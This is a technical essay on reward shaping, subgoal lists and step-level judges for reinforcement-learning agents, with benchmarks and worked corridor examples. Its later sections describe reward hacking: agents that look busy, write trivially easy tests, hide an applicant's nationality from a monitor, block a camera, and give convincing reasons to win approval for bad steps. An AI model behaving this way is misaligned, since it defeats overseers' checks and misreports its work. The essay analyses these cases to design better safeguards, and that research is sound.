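*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) used a two-level agent on the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down, get past a rolling skull, pick up the key for 100 points and climb back to open a door for 300. Earlier agents almost never reached the key by chance. The standard method, DQN, averaged 0 points, and the best competing method averaged 4.16.

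In the new agent, an upper network chose an object to reach, such as the key or a ladder, and a lower network controlled the player until the player reached it. The lower network was rewarded for reaching the chosen object, while the upper network was rewarded with the game's points. After about 2.3 million steps of practice for the lower network and 2 million more for both, the agent scored around 400 points per episode, the total for one key and one door.

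The researchers built an object detector to supply the possible subgoals. The agent had to discover which ones mattered, and it chose the key more often as training went on.

Kulkarni and colleagues also built a small task with a necessary detour. The agent starts in state 2 of a row of six, and the episode ends at state 1. The reward for ending there is 1 if the agent has visited state 6 first, and 0.01 otherwise. Moves to the right work only half the time. Ordinary Q-learning ended up with a reward of 0.01, while the two-level agent averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is 0.208, because even a perfect agent reaches state 6 before state 1 only one time in five.

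Even when the key is the subgoal, straight-line distance to it is a misleading measure of progress. Torrey (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration*, points out that the only viable path to the key nearly circles the room. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists the route as the middle ladder, the bottom right ladder, the bottom left ladder and then the key. Each ladder can also serve as a subgoal.

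Torrey's program finds such intermediate points by mapping which regions of the room connect. When its target lies in another region, it heads for the first checkpoint on the way. It identifies targets from a demonstration. If the door becomes openable just as the player touches the key, the program guesses that touching the key caused the change, and it drops the guess if the player ever touches the key without that effect. This rule would miss a prerequisite whose effect appears only later. A successful demonstration also can't show what to avoid, so the program has to learn to avoid the skull from its own failures.

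Later agents needed less help or got further in the game. The 2018 method identified the key and the doors as subgoals without labeled examples. The survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017) reports that Ape-X DQfD, which learned partly from expert play, completed the game's first level.

### Turning subgoals into potentials

A designer can also reward subgoals without building a two-level agent. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, used a potential that counts the subgoals reached so far:

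$$\Phi(h) = \eta\, c(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history of visited states, $c(h)$ is the number of subgoals reached in order, and $\eta$ sets the size of the bonus. The added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, as they do with potentials based on the current state.

Ten people each marked two subgoals on a map of four connected rooms, and five others described in words how a robot arm should pick up a box and move it. The table shows how many episodes an agent needed before it could cross the rooms within 50 steps, and how many rounds of training the arm needed to reach 60% success.

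| Potential | Four rooms | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Counts people's subgoals | 35.9 | 75.1 |
| Counts random subgoals | 37.7 | 175 |
| None | 53.9 | 110 |
| High only while the agent is at one of people's subgoals | 376 | 189 |

A designer can easily get this wrong, as the last row shows. The potential in that row drops as soon as the agent leaves a subgoal, so the designer has made leaving a new necessary setback. In the corridor, a bonus attached to cell 0 would likewise penalize the agent for walking away with the key.

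Random subgoals did little harm in the four rooms, where about 65% of them happened to lie on a best route. They slowed learning in the arm task, where none were on a best route. The evidence that people's subgoals help is weaker. Compared with no shaping, they sped up learning significantly in a third task, with a rolling ball, but not in these two. The size of the bonus also matters. A bonus of about a hundredth of the final reward worked best in both navigation tasks, and one that was too large could slow learning.

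### Letting a language model recognize subgoals

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, asked language models which of two observations showed more progress toward a goal, then trained a reward model on the answers. In a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, the learned reward gave credit for picking up the key and opening the door, although nobody had listed either as a subgoal. An agent trained on this reward reached a high success rate in a fraction of the steps needed by an agent rewarded only at the goal. This example covers only one simple world, but its problem is almost the same as the corridor's.

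The method failed in NetHack, a dungeon game that requires exploration, when the reward ignored history. An earlier version had discouraged the agent from revisiting observations by dividing each reward by the cube of the number of times the agent had seen that observation in the episode. Klissarov and colleagues got similar results without counting, by showing the language model short sequences and asking it to mark down repetition. But performance collapsed when the reward model scored only the current observation, and also when they collected all the comparisons before training instead of updating them as the agent changed. They didn't repeat these tests in the key-and-door world, so the results don't show whether its reward would have failed too.

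Language models now write out the subgoals as well. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, present MiRA, a training method for agents that use websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the task and the starting page and writes a list of subgoals. It later checks which of them the agent met. A second model, $P$, learns to predict progress from successful attempts, with labels that rise in a straight line from one completed subgoal to the next. Changes in its prediction then add to the reward:

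$$r'_t = r_t + \alpha\left[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)\right]$$

A 12-billion-parameter agent trained with MiRA completed 43.0% of 165 web tasks, compared with 35.1% for the closest alternative method with the same starting model. That is a difference of only 13 tasks, but MiRA also led on a larger set of 812 tasks, by 30.4% to 24.0%. Without the progress model, MiRA completed about 35% of the smaller set.

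MiRA's shaping reward lacks the discount that potential-based shaping requires, and MiRA trains its estimate of final success separately, so the usual guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply. The researchers acknowledge this, and found that a larger weight $\alpha$ lowered success. MiRA's labels also credit wasted steps, as elapsed-time labels for robot video do.

### When the list is wrong

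A list of subgoals that leaves out the key works no better than the distance judge. If the subgoals are "reach the door" and "reach the goal", the agent gets the reward for reaching the door and then gets stuck there. The designer can let the system revise the list when the agent stalls, but this requires a way to detect the stall. *HIPIF* (2026) trains agents to propose their own subgoals and penalizes an agent that repeats the same action and gets the same observation under the same subgoal. Pushing at the locked door would trigger this penalty, but walking back past the same cells with the key would not. However, revising the list takes extra planning, and the penalty shows only that the agent is stuck, not that it lacks a key.

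Even a list of real subgoals may omit places the agent needs to reach. Sutton and colleagues built a world of four rooms with options that led only to hallways. Those options sped up planning when the goal was a hallway, but an agent using only them could never reach a goal in the middle of a room. Allowing single steps as well solved the problem but gave the agent more choices to explore.

An agent loses credit for skipping a subgoal on its list, even if the subgoal was unnecessary. With MiRA's lists, 79% of attempts that completed every subgoal succeeded, but about 40% of successful attempts were marked as missing at least one. Some had taken another valid route, and in others the checker had overlooked a completed subgoal. A judge should therefore treat such a list as evidence of progress, not a set of requirements.

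When subgoals aren't serializable, the agent has to undo some of them later. For example, if the lock in the corridor keeps the key, a measure that gives credit for holding the key falls when the door opens. A measure that gives credit for having picked up the key never falls, but it gives the agent no reason to keep the key until it reaches the door. Giving credit for "has the key or has opened the door" avoids both problems, but the designer has to know how the lock works to write that condition.

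### Bonuses that the agent can farm

Suppose the agent earns 0.5 every time it picks up the key, and it can put the key down again. With a discount factor of 0.9, endlessly picking up and dropping the key is worth 2.63, counted from the first pickup, while going on to the goal is worth only 1.03.

If the agent gets a bonus only the first time it picks up the key, it has no incentive to drop the key and pick it up again. But if it loses the key by accident, going back for it earns nothing, so the necessary detour looks worthless again. The designer also has to record which bonuses the agent has received.

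A potential of 0.5 for holding the key handles both cases. The agent gains 0.45 when it picks the key up and loses 0.5 when it drops it, so repeating the cycle never produces a net gain, but recovering a lost key is still rewarded. On the shortest plan, the agent loses 0.05 on each of the five steps after the pickup and 0.5 on entering the goal, which exactly cancels the bonus after discounting. The final reward of 1 still makes finishing worthwhile. However, this potential gives little help to a learner that looks only one step ahead, because it sees the bonus only from the cell next to the key.

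Bonuses for activity can keep an agent busy without helping it finish. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software projects. Because the model almost never made the tests pass, Verma added rewards for signs of work, such as running commands and changing the code. The training run became stable, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Verma concludes that the rewards taught the model to look busy. However, the average reward fell from 0.196 to 0.181 over most of the run, which is stronger evidence that the model failed to learn the task than that it got better at collecting points. Verma also blames the model's limited ability and the small set of about 280 tasks.

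Verma's remedy is to give bonuses only if the task succeeds. An agent that repeatedly fills in a web form without submitting it then earns nothing. Each bonus must also be given only once, since an agent could otherwise collect it ten times before finishing.

Making every bonus depend on success also removes feedback early in training, when the agent needs it most. Suppose an untrained agent fetches the key in 20% of attempts and reaches the goal in 1%, and it learns by comparing eight attempts at a time. About 83% of these groups contain an attempt that got the key, but only 8% contain a success, so the agent learns nothing from the other 92%.

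Verma therefore suggests attaching different conditions to different rewards. Rewards for valid commands and penalties for unsafe actions or loops always apply. Rewards for progress apply once a program has checked the result, for example that the form contains the correct values and not merely that the agent clicked on it. Rewards for extras such as efficiency apply only after success or verified progress. Someone has to write a separate check for each new reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every added shaping reward gives the agent something new to exploit.

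### Who has to look ahead

Sutton and colleagues took their subgoals as given and left open where they should come from. Later methods have all relied on some knowledge of what lies ahead. Okudo and Yamada got it from people, Torrey from a demonstration, and MiRA from a language model. Other programs look for states that appear often in successful attempts but not in failed ones, or for bottlenecks between well-connected regions. Comparing successes with failures would identify the key in the corridor as a subgoal, but only after the agent had succeeded several times by luck.

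Rewarding subgoals thus moves the need for foresight from the judge to whoever writes the list. But that person needs to know only one fact about the door, while a judge of single steps has to be right about nine moves in the corridor, and about many more if the agent wanders. People without special training can often supply such facts. All five people who described the robot-arm task named the same two subgoals, reaching a position from which the arm could grasp the box and then grasping it. A designer can also test a proposed subgoal before training by comparing rollouts that start with it already met to rollouts that don't.

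A language model can supply subgoals only as far as its information about the rules allows. Klissarov and colleagues found that a model's preferences almost perfectly matched the value of positions in the word game Wordle. When they changed what the colors in the game meant, the match became very poor, but it recovered once they explained the new rules in the prompt. If a door in the designer's task opens in some unusual way, the designer should explain this to the model before asking it for subgoals.

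## Testing a judge before relying on it

Subgoals, wider windows and better questions can make a judge less short-sighted, but a designer still has to test whether the judge scores necessary setbacks correctly. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this, because setbacks make up only a small share of the steps in most tasks.

### What overall accuracy hides

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 steps, a judge marks each step as progress or regress. Only mistakes should be marked as regress.

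| Type of step | Steps | Share marked as regress | Steps judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary setback | 60 | 70% | 18 |
| Mistake | 140 | 80% | 112 |
| Plain progress | 800 | 2% | 784 |
| All | 1,000 | 17% | 914 |

The judge is 91.4% accurate overall, but it scores a necessary setback correctly only 30% of the time. If its errors are independent, a plan with three necessary setbacks avoids a penalty only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, since a judge that doesn't account for what a key is for will tend to mark down every step toward it. If the judge always got all three setbacks right or all three wrong, the plan would avoid a penalty 30% of the time, which is still poor.

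Suppose a second judge marks 10% of the setbacks, 50% of the mistakes and 2% of the plain progress as regress. It is only 90.8% accurate, which is lower than the first judge, but the plan with three setbacks avoids a penalty 72.9% of the time. The first judge may still be the better choice if missed mistakes do serious harm. A judge that never marked anything as regress would be 86% accurate.

### Matching each setback with two look-alikes

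A better test compares steps that look alike but deserve different scores.

1. Collect successful episodes that contain known necessary setbacks. In a small simulated world, a search can prove that a setback is necessary. In a larger one, the designer can build in a prerequisite, such as a locked file whose password is in another folder.
2. Pair each setback with a similar-looking mistake and a useless detour. All three should lower the progress measure by the same amount.
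3. Have the judge score all three with the window, question and cutoff that it will have in use.
4. Report the error rate on setbacks separately, next to the rates for mistakes and useless detours.
5. If the scores are numbers, count how often the setback scores highest and the mistake lowest. Random scores would produce the right order one time in six.

| Task | Necessary setback | Similar-looking mistake | Useless detour |
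|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Step left to fetch the key | Step left with the key in hand and no steps to spare | Step left with the key in hand and steps to spare |
| Heated mug | Take the cold mug out of the cabinet to heat it | Take the hot mug out and leave it on the counter | Take the hot mug out and put it straight back |
| Price function | Move a caller to the new format, so two tests fail for now | Misspell the function's name in a caller, so the same two tests fail | Delete a correct caller and retype it unchanged |

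The test set includes mistakes and useless detours as well as necessary setbacks. A judge that approves every step would make no errors on the necessary setbacks, but it would wrongly approve the mistakes. The useless detours expose a judge that approves any step resembling preparation.

A judge can tell the three steps apart only if its input shows how they differ. In the corridor, a camera pointed at the floor shows the same picture for all three. It helps to run the test again with the full history and the rules of the task in the prompt. If the errors disappear, the designer should change the judge's input; otherwise, the designer needs a different question or a different judge.

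The number of setbacks limits how much the test can show. With 60 setbacks and a measured error rate of 70%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 82%. If the judge makes no errors on 60 setbacks, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 5%. At a 5% error rate, a plan with three setbacks still has a 14% chance of at least one penalty. Sixty setbacks from one task also provide much less evidence than sixty from different tasks, because a single misunderstanding could affect them all.

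Simpler checks don't replace this test. Checking whether a judge ranks milestone actions above idle ones misses setbacks that complete no milestone, and a judge's average error over robot video mostly reflects the footage in which nothing goes wrong.

### A separate label for exploration

Two large benchmarks from 2026 have no label for necessary setbacks, but each tests related judgments. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 episodes in which language-model agents answered questions, searched the web, called software functions or served customers. Two experts independently labeled each of the 8,509 steps and then settled their disagreements.

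A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Fan and colleagues included the 0 to avoid penalizing agents for seeking information they need, since agents often have to learn the limits of their environment by trial and error. For example, trying a valid web address that returns an error gets 0, but repeating the attempt unchanged gets −1. Correcting an earlier mistake gets +1.

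The best of 20 language models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on, matched the experts' label on 81.6% of the steps. It correctly located the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of the episodes. The two experts agreed with each other on 89.1% of the steps.

Fan and colleagues found that neutral steps were the hardest to recognize for both of the models they examined in detail. They explain that whether such a step was useful often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent does or doesn't rely on the evidence it found. The judges received the whole episode but were told to avoid hindsight and consider only what the agent knew at the time. That rule prevents a judge from rewarding luck, but it also prevents the judge from using the later events that would have made these steps easier to label.

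Errors on neutral steps barely affect the overall score. The benchmark's published counts imply that only about 5% of its steps are neutral, so a judge could get every one wrong and lose about five points. A judge that answered +1 every time would score about 63%, higher than eight of the eleven open-weight models in the study.

When the judges misread a neutral step, they usually gave it +1. This is evidence against the idea that judges punish every detour, though the process reward models studied by Qiu and colleagues did penalize a useful KeyError. Fan and colleagues also describe judges that invent constraints and reject correct steps, but they don't report how often this happens. They found that judges confuse acceptable exploration, redundant attempts and necessary exhaustive searches. An agent that opens one drawer after another to find a key could be doing any of the three.

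A label of 0 can still discourage a step if a designer uses the labels for training. The average label in the benchmark's successful episodes is about 0.8, so a training method that subtracts this average would treat a step labeled 0 as about 0.8 below average. A necessary setback therefore needs the same +1 as any other step on the best route.

### Judging progress between subgoals

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested judges on agents that operate a Linux desktop with a mouse and keyboard. The benchmark has 305 tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals each, which the agent has to complete in order. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal.

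The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with human reviewers who labeled the same steps independently. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, which averages the results for "yes" and "no" answers so that the rarer answer counts as much as the common one.

| Question about the step | Human reviewers | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
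| Is that subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge recognizes a finished subgoal almost as well as people do, but it is much worse than they are at judging progress in the steps that lead there. The gap on progress may be even larger than measured, because that score includes only steps for which the judge had already answered the first two questions correctly.

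Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective. If a menu option is in a submenu the agent hasn't opened, it is hard to tell whether the option is missing or just hidden. If an edit adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, judges could reasonably disagree about whether it is progress. The price function raises the same difficulty, because a correct edit makes tests fail for a while.

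The judge was too optimistic about feasibility. Annotators considered the subgoal infeasible in 15.3% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 5.1%. With reasoning switched off, its rate rose to 9.7% and it scored higher on this question, at 67.5. More reasoning improved its judgments of progress and completion but worsened those of feasibility. An overoptimistic judge could approve of an agent that keeps pursuing a subgoal it cannot achieve.

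Several of the labeling rules would also cause trouble in tasks with necessary setbacks:

- A subgoal is feasible if the right actions could still complete it, but infeasible if a missing precondition blocks it. A locked door whose key is in another room fits both descriptions. If the annotator chooses "infeasible", every step toward the key automatically counts as no progress.
- Checking something counts as progress only if it matters to the evaluation of the subgoal, for example by revealing that the previous approach was wrong. A sensible check that happens to find no problem usually earns nothing.
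- A step can belong to the current subgoal or the next one, but not to an earlier one. The labels therefore have no place for a step that deliberately undoes finished work, as the Eight Puzzle requires.

The judge agreed with the annotators on whether a whole subgoal was complete 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the reviewers. Wang and colleagues reasonably use this agreement to justify letting the judge rank agents by the tasks they finish. They also use its progress labels to compare how well agents click, type and scroll, but those labels are much less reliable.

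### When the judge raises a false alarm

A designer can check only the steps that a judge has flagged, which takes less work than labeling every step and finds setbacks that the judge mistook for errors. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, did this for customer-support and data-analysis agents. Their judges saw the episode only up to the current step. Experienced data scientists then reviewed each flag after seeing the whole episode.

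Of the 1,131 flags, 287 (25%) were rejected. The rejection rate varied greatly between judges. In one case, a judge flagged a reasonable intermediate step too early.

| Judge | Flags | Flags in the right place | Flags the reviewers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 362 | 68 (16%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 266 | 187 (41%) |
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 248 | 216 | 32 (13%) |

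Qwen3 had the lowest share of false alarms but also found the fewest real errors. With high reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B put 68% more flags in the right place. Nobody checked the steps that no judge flagged, so the number of errors all three missed is unknown.

Part of the strictness may come from the instructions. Pisupati and colleagues told the judges to report any error, including an inefficient or unnecessary step. A short-sighted judge that follows this rule will flag a trip to fetch a key if it doesn't see why the agent needs the key.

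The false-alarm rate also doesn't show how a judge treats setbacks. In the invented example above, 58 of the judge's 170 flags are false alarms, and 42 of those 58 are necessary setbacks. Another judge could have 58 false alarms with no necessary setbacks among them. Designers need to sort the rejected flags by type to learn which kind of judge they have. Because the reviewers knew what happened later in each episode, they may have rejected some fair warnings about steps that succeeded by luck.

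The harm a false alarm does depends on how the training system uses it. *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model scores whole episodes. An episode gets zero if it contains unrelated, invented or redundant steps "without clear justification". Otherwise, correct solutions score in a high range and incorrect ones in a low range.

Under this rule, one misjudged setback can cancel the reward for a successful episode. If the first invented judge treated every setback it marked as a redundant step, a successful plan with three setbacks would get zero reward 97.3% of the time. A failed attempt without suspicious steps could then score higher than the success. The exception for justified steps offers some protection, but it also encourages the agent to write convincing reasons for whatever it does. The judge also receives a reference solution, which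 should help more if it includes the detour.

AgentEvolver also uses a separate prompt to label single steps. In an episode with a positive score, a step is "GOOD" if it contributed to the solution and "BAD" if it was irrelevant, neutral or harmful. In a failed episode, a step is "GOOD" only if it corrected or reduced an error. So if an agent fetches the key and then runs out of time, the steps toward the key are "BAD".

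These labels still helped when they were given a low weight. Zhai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and computer apps. The agent reached about 55% with outcome rewards alone and about 59% with a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 on the step labels. At a weight of 0.3, it learned fastest at first but ended at 43%. They suggest that it had learned to earn good labels from the judge instead of completing the task. They didn't test whether misjudged detours caused the drop, but the result is a good reason to keep the weight low until a judge has passed a test on setbacks.

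### Backtracking in written reasoning

Language models that reason in writing often start on one approach, notice a problem and try another. The false start may be avoidable, but once the model has made it, going back is necessary, just as it is necessary to take the cold mug out of the cabinet.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) examined how process reward models handle such corrections in mathematics. They collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without errors and one with errors that the writer later corrected. They also tested the models on single steps from 800 other solutions. The first two columns of numbers show how often each model recognized a solution as correct.

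| Process reward model | Solutions without errors | Solutions with corrected errors | Correct steps it accepted | Accepted steps that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% | 97.2% | 63.4% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% | 35.1% | 93.6% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% | 37.6% | 86.3% |
| Yang and colleagues' model | – | – | 80.6% | 85.0% |

All three existing models did worse on solutions with corrections. That alone doesn't prove that they marked down the corrections, because those solutions also contain real errors that a judge should notice. In the step test, Skywork and Math-Shepherd rejected more than 60% of the correct steps, though the results aren't broken down for corrections. The Qwen model instead accepted many wrong steps.

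Yang and colleagues blame developers' usual practice of keeping only the steps up to the first error when they prepare training data from a failed solution, so the model never sees a correct step after a wrong one. Rollout labels, such as those *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes for Math-Shepherd, can instead give a wrong step a high score if the model that finishes the solution recovers from the mistake.

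But the labels don't fully determine how strict a judge will be. When Yang and colleagues trained another model on the Math-Shepherd data, it accepted 99.4% of the correct steps, compared with 37.6% for the original. The starting model or the cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect" must also have made a difference, so a test should use the exact model and cutoff the designer plans to use.

The researchers trained their own model with two additional rules: a step that builds on an earlier error is wrong, and a step that corrects the error or begins a sound new approach is right. It was the most balanced model in the step test. On a standard test of 500 problems, with 64 solutions to choose from for each, it picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best model. On 30 harder competition problems, it only tied with Math-Shepherd.

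A test needs pointless changes of direction as well as useful ones, because a judge that gives credit to all backtracking would also be mistaken. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had people label 1,236 long pieces of reasoning in mathematics, programming, science and general problem-solving. On average, 67.8% of the passages in which a model reconsidered its work didn't lead to the right answer, and 27% of the sections were redundant. These shares are probably higher than usual, because they selected reasoning that was likely to contain errors. The reasoning also came from early reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1.

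More recent instructions to judges explicitly give credit for backtracking. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 to judge possible next steps in a solution. Their prompt counts correcting an error or ruling out an important possibility as substantial progress, the same as deriving a useful result. Two doctoral students reviewed 100 positive and 100 negative labels, and both accepted 88% of the positive labels and 85% of the negative ones. But they saw the judge's label and justification before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 200 steps were corrections, so the judge's error rate on backtracking is unknown.

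Other scoring rules give no credit for recovering from a mistake. The method in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewards a step only if it makes the model more confident in the right answer than it was after any earlier step. Suppose that confidence rises from 20% to 50%, falls to 10% during a false start, returns to 50% when the model abandons it, and then rises to 80%. The first and last rises earn a reward, but abandoning the false start earns nothing because it only returns confidence to its earlier peak. The rule does prevent a model from collecting rewards by repeatedly making and correcting the same mistake.

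## Judging live, and short-sighted feedback chosen for safety

Some judges have to decide before they can see a step's consequences. If an agent is about to change a customer's account or delete a file, someone must allow or stop it before it acts. In the corridor, a live judge sees the agent turn away from the goal and must decide whether to let it continue.

The right decision depends on what each kind of error would cost. Suppose the judge can't see whether the agent in cell 3 has the key. If it doesn't, the step left is necessary, and stopping the agent for good forfeits a return of 0.430. If it does, the step wastes two moves and lowers the return from 0.810 to 0.656. Where $p$ is the chance that the step is necessary, the judge should allow it when

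$$0.430\,p > 0.154\,(1-p)$$

which means whenever $p$ is above 26%. A judge should thus allow some retreats that it thinks are probably useless. The threshold rises quickly if a wrong step does lasting harm.

| What a wrong step would cost | Loss | Allow the step if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Two wasted moves | 0.154 | 26% |
| The whole task | 0.810 | 65% |
| The whole task, plus outside damage worth 5 | 5.810 | 93% |

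### Stopping only what does lasting harm

A live judge therefore needs separate verdicts for "unproductive so far" and "harmful or irreversible", and only the second should stop the agent at once. In Mohammadi's simulated help desk, for example, looking up an order twice wastes a moment, while issuing a refund without checking eligibility sends out money that may be hard to recover.

A program can often catch the harmful kind without judging progress. Mohammadi's rule checker caught all 50 refunds that skipped the eligibility check and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. An additional rule, which required the agent to use its tools in a fixed sequence, also caught all 50 cases in which the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy. But when a real agent handled refunds in the same setting, this rule flagged 27 of the 47 episodes that the original checker had passed.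 A fixed sequence leaves little room for detours, so breaking it is a poor reason to stop an agent.

False alarms also matter more when they interrupt work. The best language-model judge in those tests flagged none of the 100 correct runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs contained an error, nearly half of the judge's alarms could then be false.

Listing dangerous actions in advance gives only partial protection. A designer can prevent an agent from permanently deleting files, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that there are usually many ways to bring about the same result. The verdict "unproductive so far" also needs a step limit, because without one an agent could keep pushing at the locked door forever.

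### Asking for the plan

The judge can learn more by asking the agent what a puzzling step is for. Leike and colleagues suggested splitting an agent into a part that writes a readable plan and a part that carries it out, so that a user can review the plan first. In the corridor, the plan might be: "The door is locked. I will have the key in three moves and then return." The judge can check the lock at once and look for the key after three moves. If there is no key, trusting the agent has wasted six moves, three out and three back.

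A plan is easier to check if it includes an observable result, a deadline and the later step that needs the result. "I am getting into a better position" includes none of these. The later step matters because an agent can deliver a promised result that serves no purpose. For example, an agent that already has the key could promise to be in cell 0 in three moves and arrive on time, though no later step needs it to be there.

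Even a specific plan is only evidence that a retreat is necessary. Suppose 30% of an agent's retreats are necessary, and the agent gives a convincing reason for 90% of those but for only 30% of its mistakes. A convincing reason then raises the chance that a retreat is necessary from 30% to 56%. If training rewards the agent for winning approval, it may learn to give equally convincing reasons for 90% of its mistakes. The chance would then fall back to 30%, and the reasons would no longer help the judge tell necessary retreats from mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a judge may hear the agent's reasons before scoring a step, but warn that this can make the agent more likely to win approval for a bad step.

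Language models don't reliably catch empty promises by reading them. In Mohammadi's tests, the judge that caught every skipped eligibility check was much worse at noticing promises the agent had invented in its reply to the customer. It flagged one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 cases. A program should therefore compare the promised result with the actual state of the system wherever it can. The designer can also have the judge score each step with and without the agent's explanation, and have a person review the steps whose scores rise most when the explanation is included.

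### Leaving the verdict open

If the judge can't tell what a harmless step is for, it can mark the step "open" and set a deadline for judging it. The training program should exclude open steps until they are judged, because even a temporary score of 0 could discourage them.

The wait delays learning, and the first judgment can distort the second. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines how earlier scores bias a language model's later ones. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the effect in the one pairing of model and task on which the researchers tested them. It is safer to have a fresh session make the final judgment without seeing the earlier score.

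Waiting to see outcomes before judging creates another problem if the judgments train the agent, because the agent then has a reason to arrange outcomes that look good to the judge. Some researchers therefore propose withholding outcomes from the judge.

### Why shorten the learner's view

A plan to cheat can look just like a necessary detour to a learner, since both reduce reward at first and increase it later. In Camera Dropbox, a small simulated world, an agent on a four-by-four grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and every other step loses 0.01. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box in the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can put both in the hole and earn about 2 points instead of 1, so an ordinary far-sighted learner has an incentive to block the camera.

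Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking*, in which at least two steps are needed together to earn an undeserved reward. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), removes the learner's reason to plan such a combination. The two kinds of training choose actions as follows:

$$\text{Ordinary: } \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\left[r^I_t + \sum_{k\ge 1}\gamma^k r^I_{t+k}\right] \qquad \text{MONA: } \arg\max_a\; \left[r^I_t + r^A_t\right]$$

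As before, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the judge's approval. Training works like this:

1. The agent attempts the task, and the program records every step.
2. The judge scores how useful each action seems for the rest of the task, without using what actually happened afterwards.
3. The program adds this approval to the step's immediate reward.
4. The program cuts the episode into single steps and trains on each one separately, so no later reward counts toward an earlier action.

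Pushing a box in front of the camera now earns −0.01 plus the judge's approval score for the move. The reward for the second box can't make up for a lack of approval. The agent still has a reason to make each action look good to the judge, so MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A programming agent could write code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the judge can evaluate accurately.

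### What happened in the tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. Each comparison used the same rewards for both methods, so only the learner's horizon differed. Two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, and had two steps per episode.

| Environment | First step | Second step | How the agent can cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write ten tests for a problem | Write code that passes them | Write correct tests that are too easy |
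| Loans | Summarize an application without the applicant's nationality | Accept or reject, seeing only the summary | Hide the nationality in the summary |
| Camera Dropbox | Up to 50 moves on the grid | – | Block the camera |

In the programming task, the first reward checked whether the tests were valid and correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training led the agent to write tests that were trivial to pass, such as tests that all expected the same output. On average across ten runs of each method, this agent earned more measured reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

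In the loan data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality in every case but the applicant's finances in only 70%. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about that much. The ordinary agent scored more. It had learned to describe the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, while penalties from a monitor that looked for nationality stayed below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers switched the nationality on otherwise identical applications, only the ordinary agent's score fell sharply.

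*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports rates from the data that the original team released. After ordinary training, an agent with a small neural network blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes. After MONA, it never did, and it behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues mention that the agent learned to block the camera in only two of their three ordinary training runs.

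These tests are deliberately simple, and the researchers built each one so that cheating would be rewarded. They are good evidence that a short horizon can remove the incentive to cheat over several steps, but weak evidence about how well MONA would work on a long, open-ended task.

### The judge still has to see the detour

Under MONA, the learner optimizes for the short term and the judge has to look far ahead. The agent therefore learns a necessary detour only if the judge sees its purpose. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the judge's approval equals the true value of the next state. But a judge who doesn't know about the lock would still send the agent in the corridor to the door.

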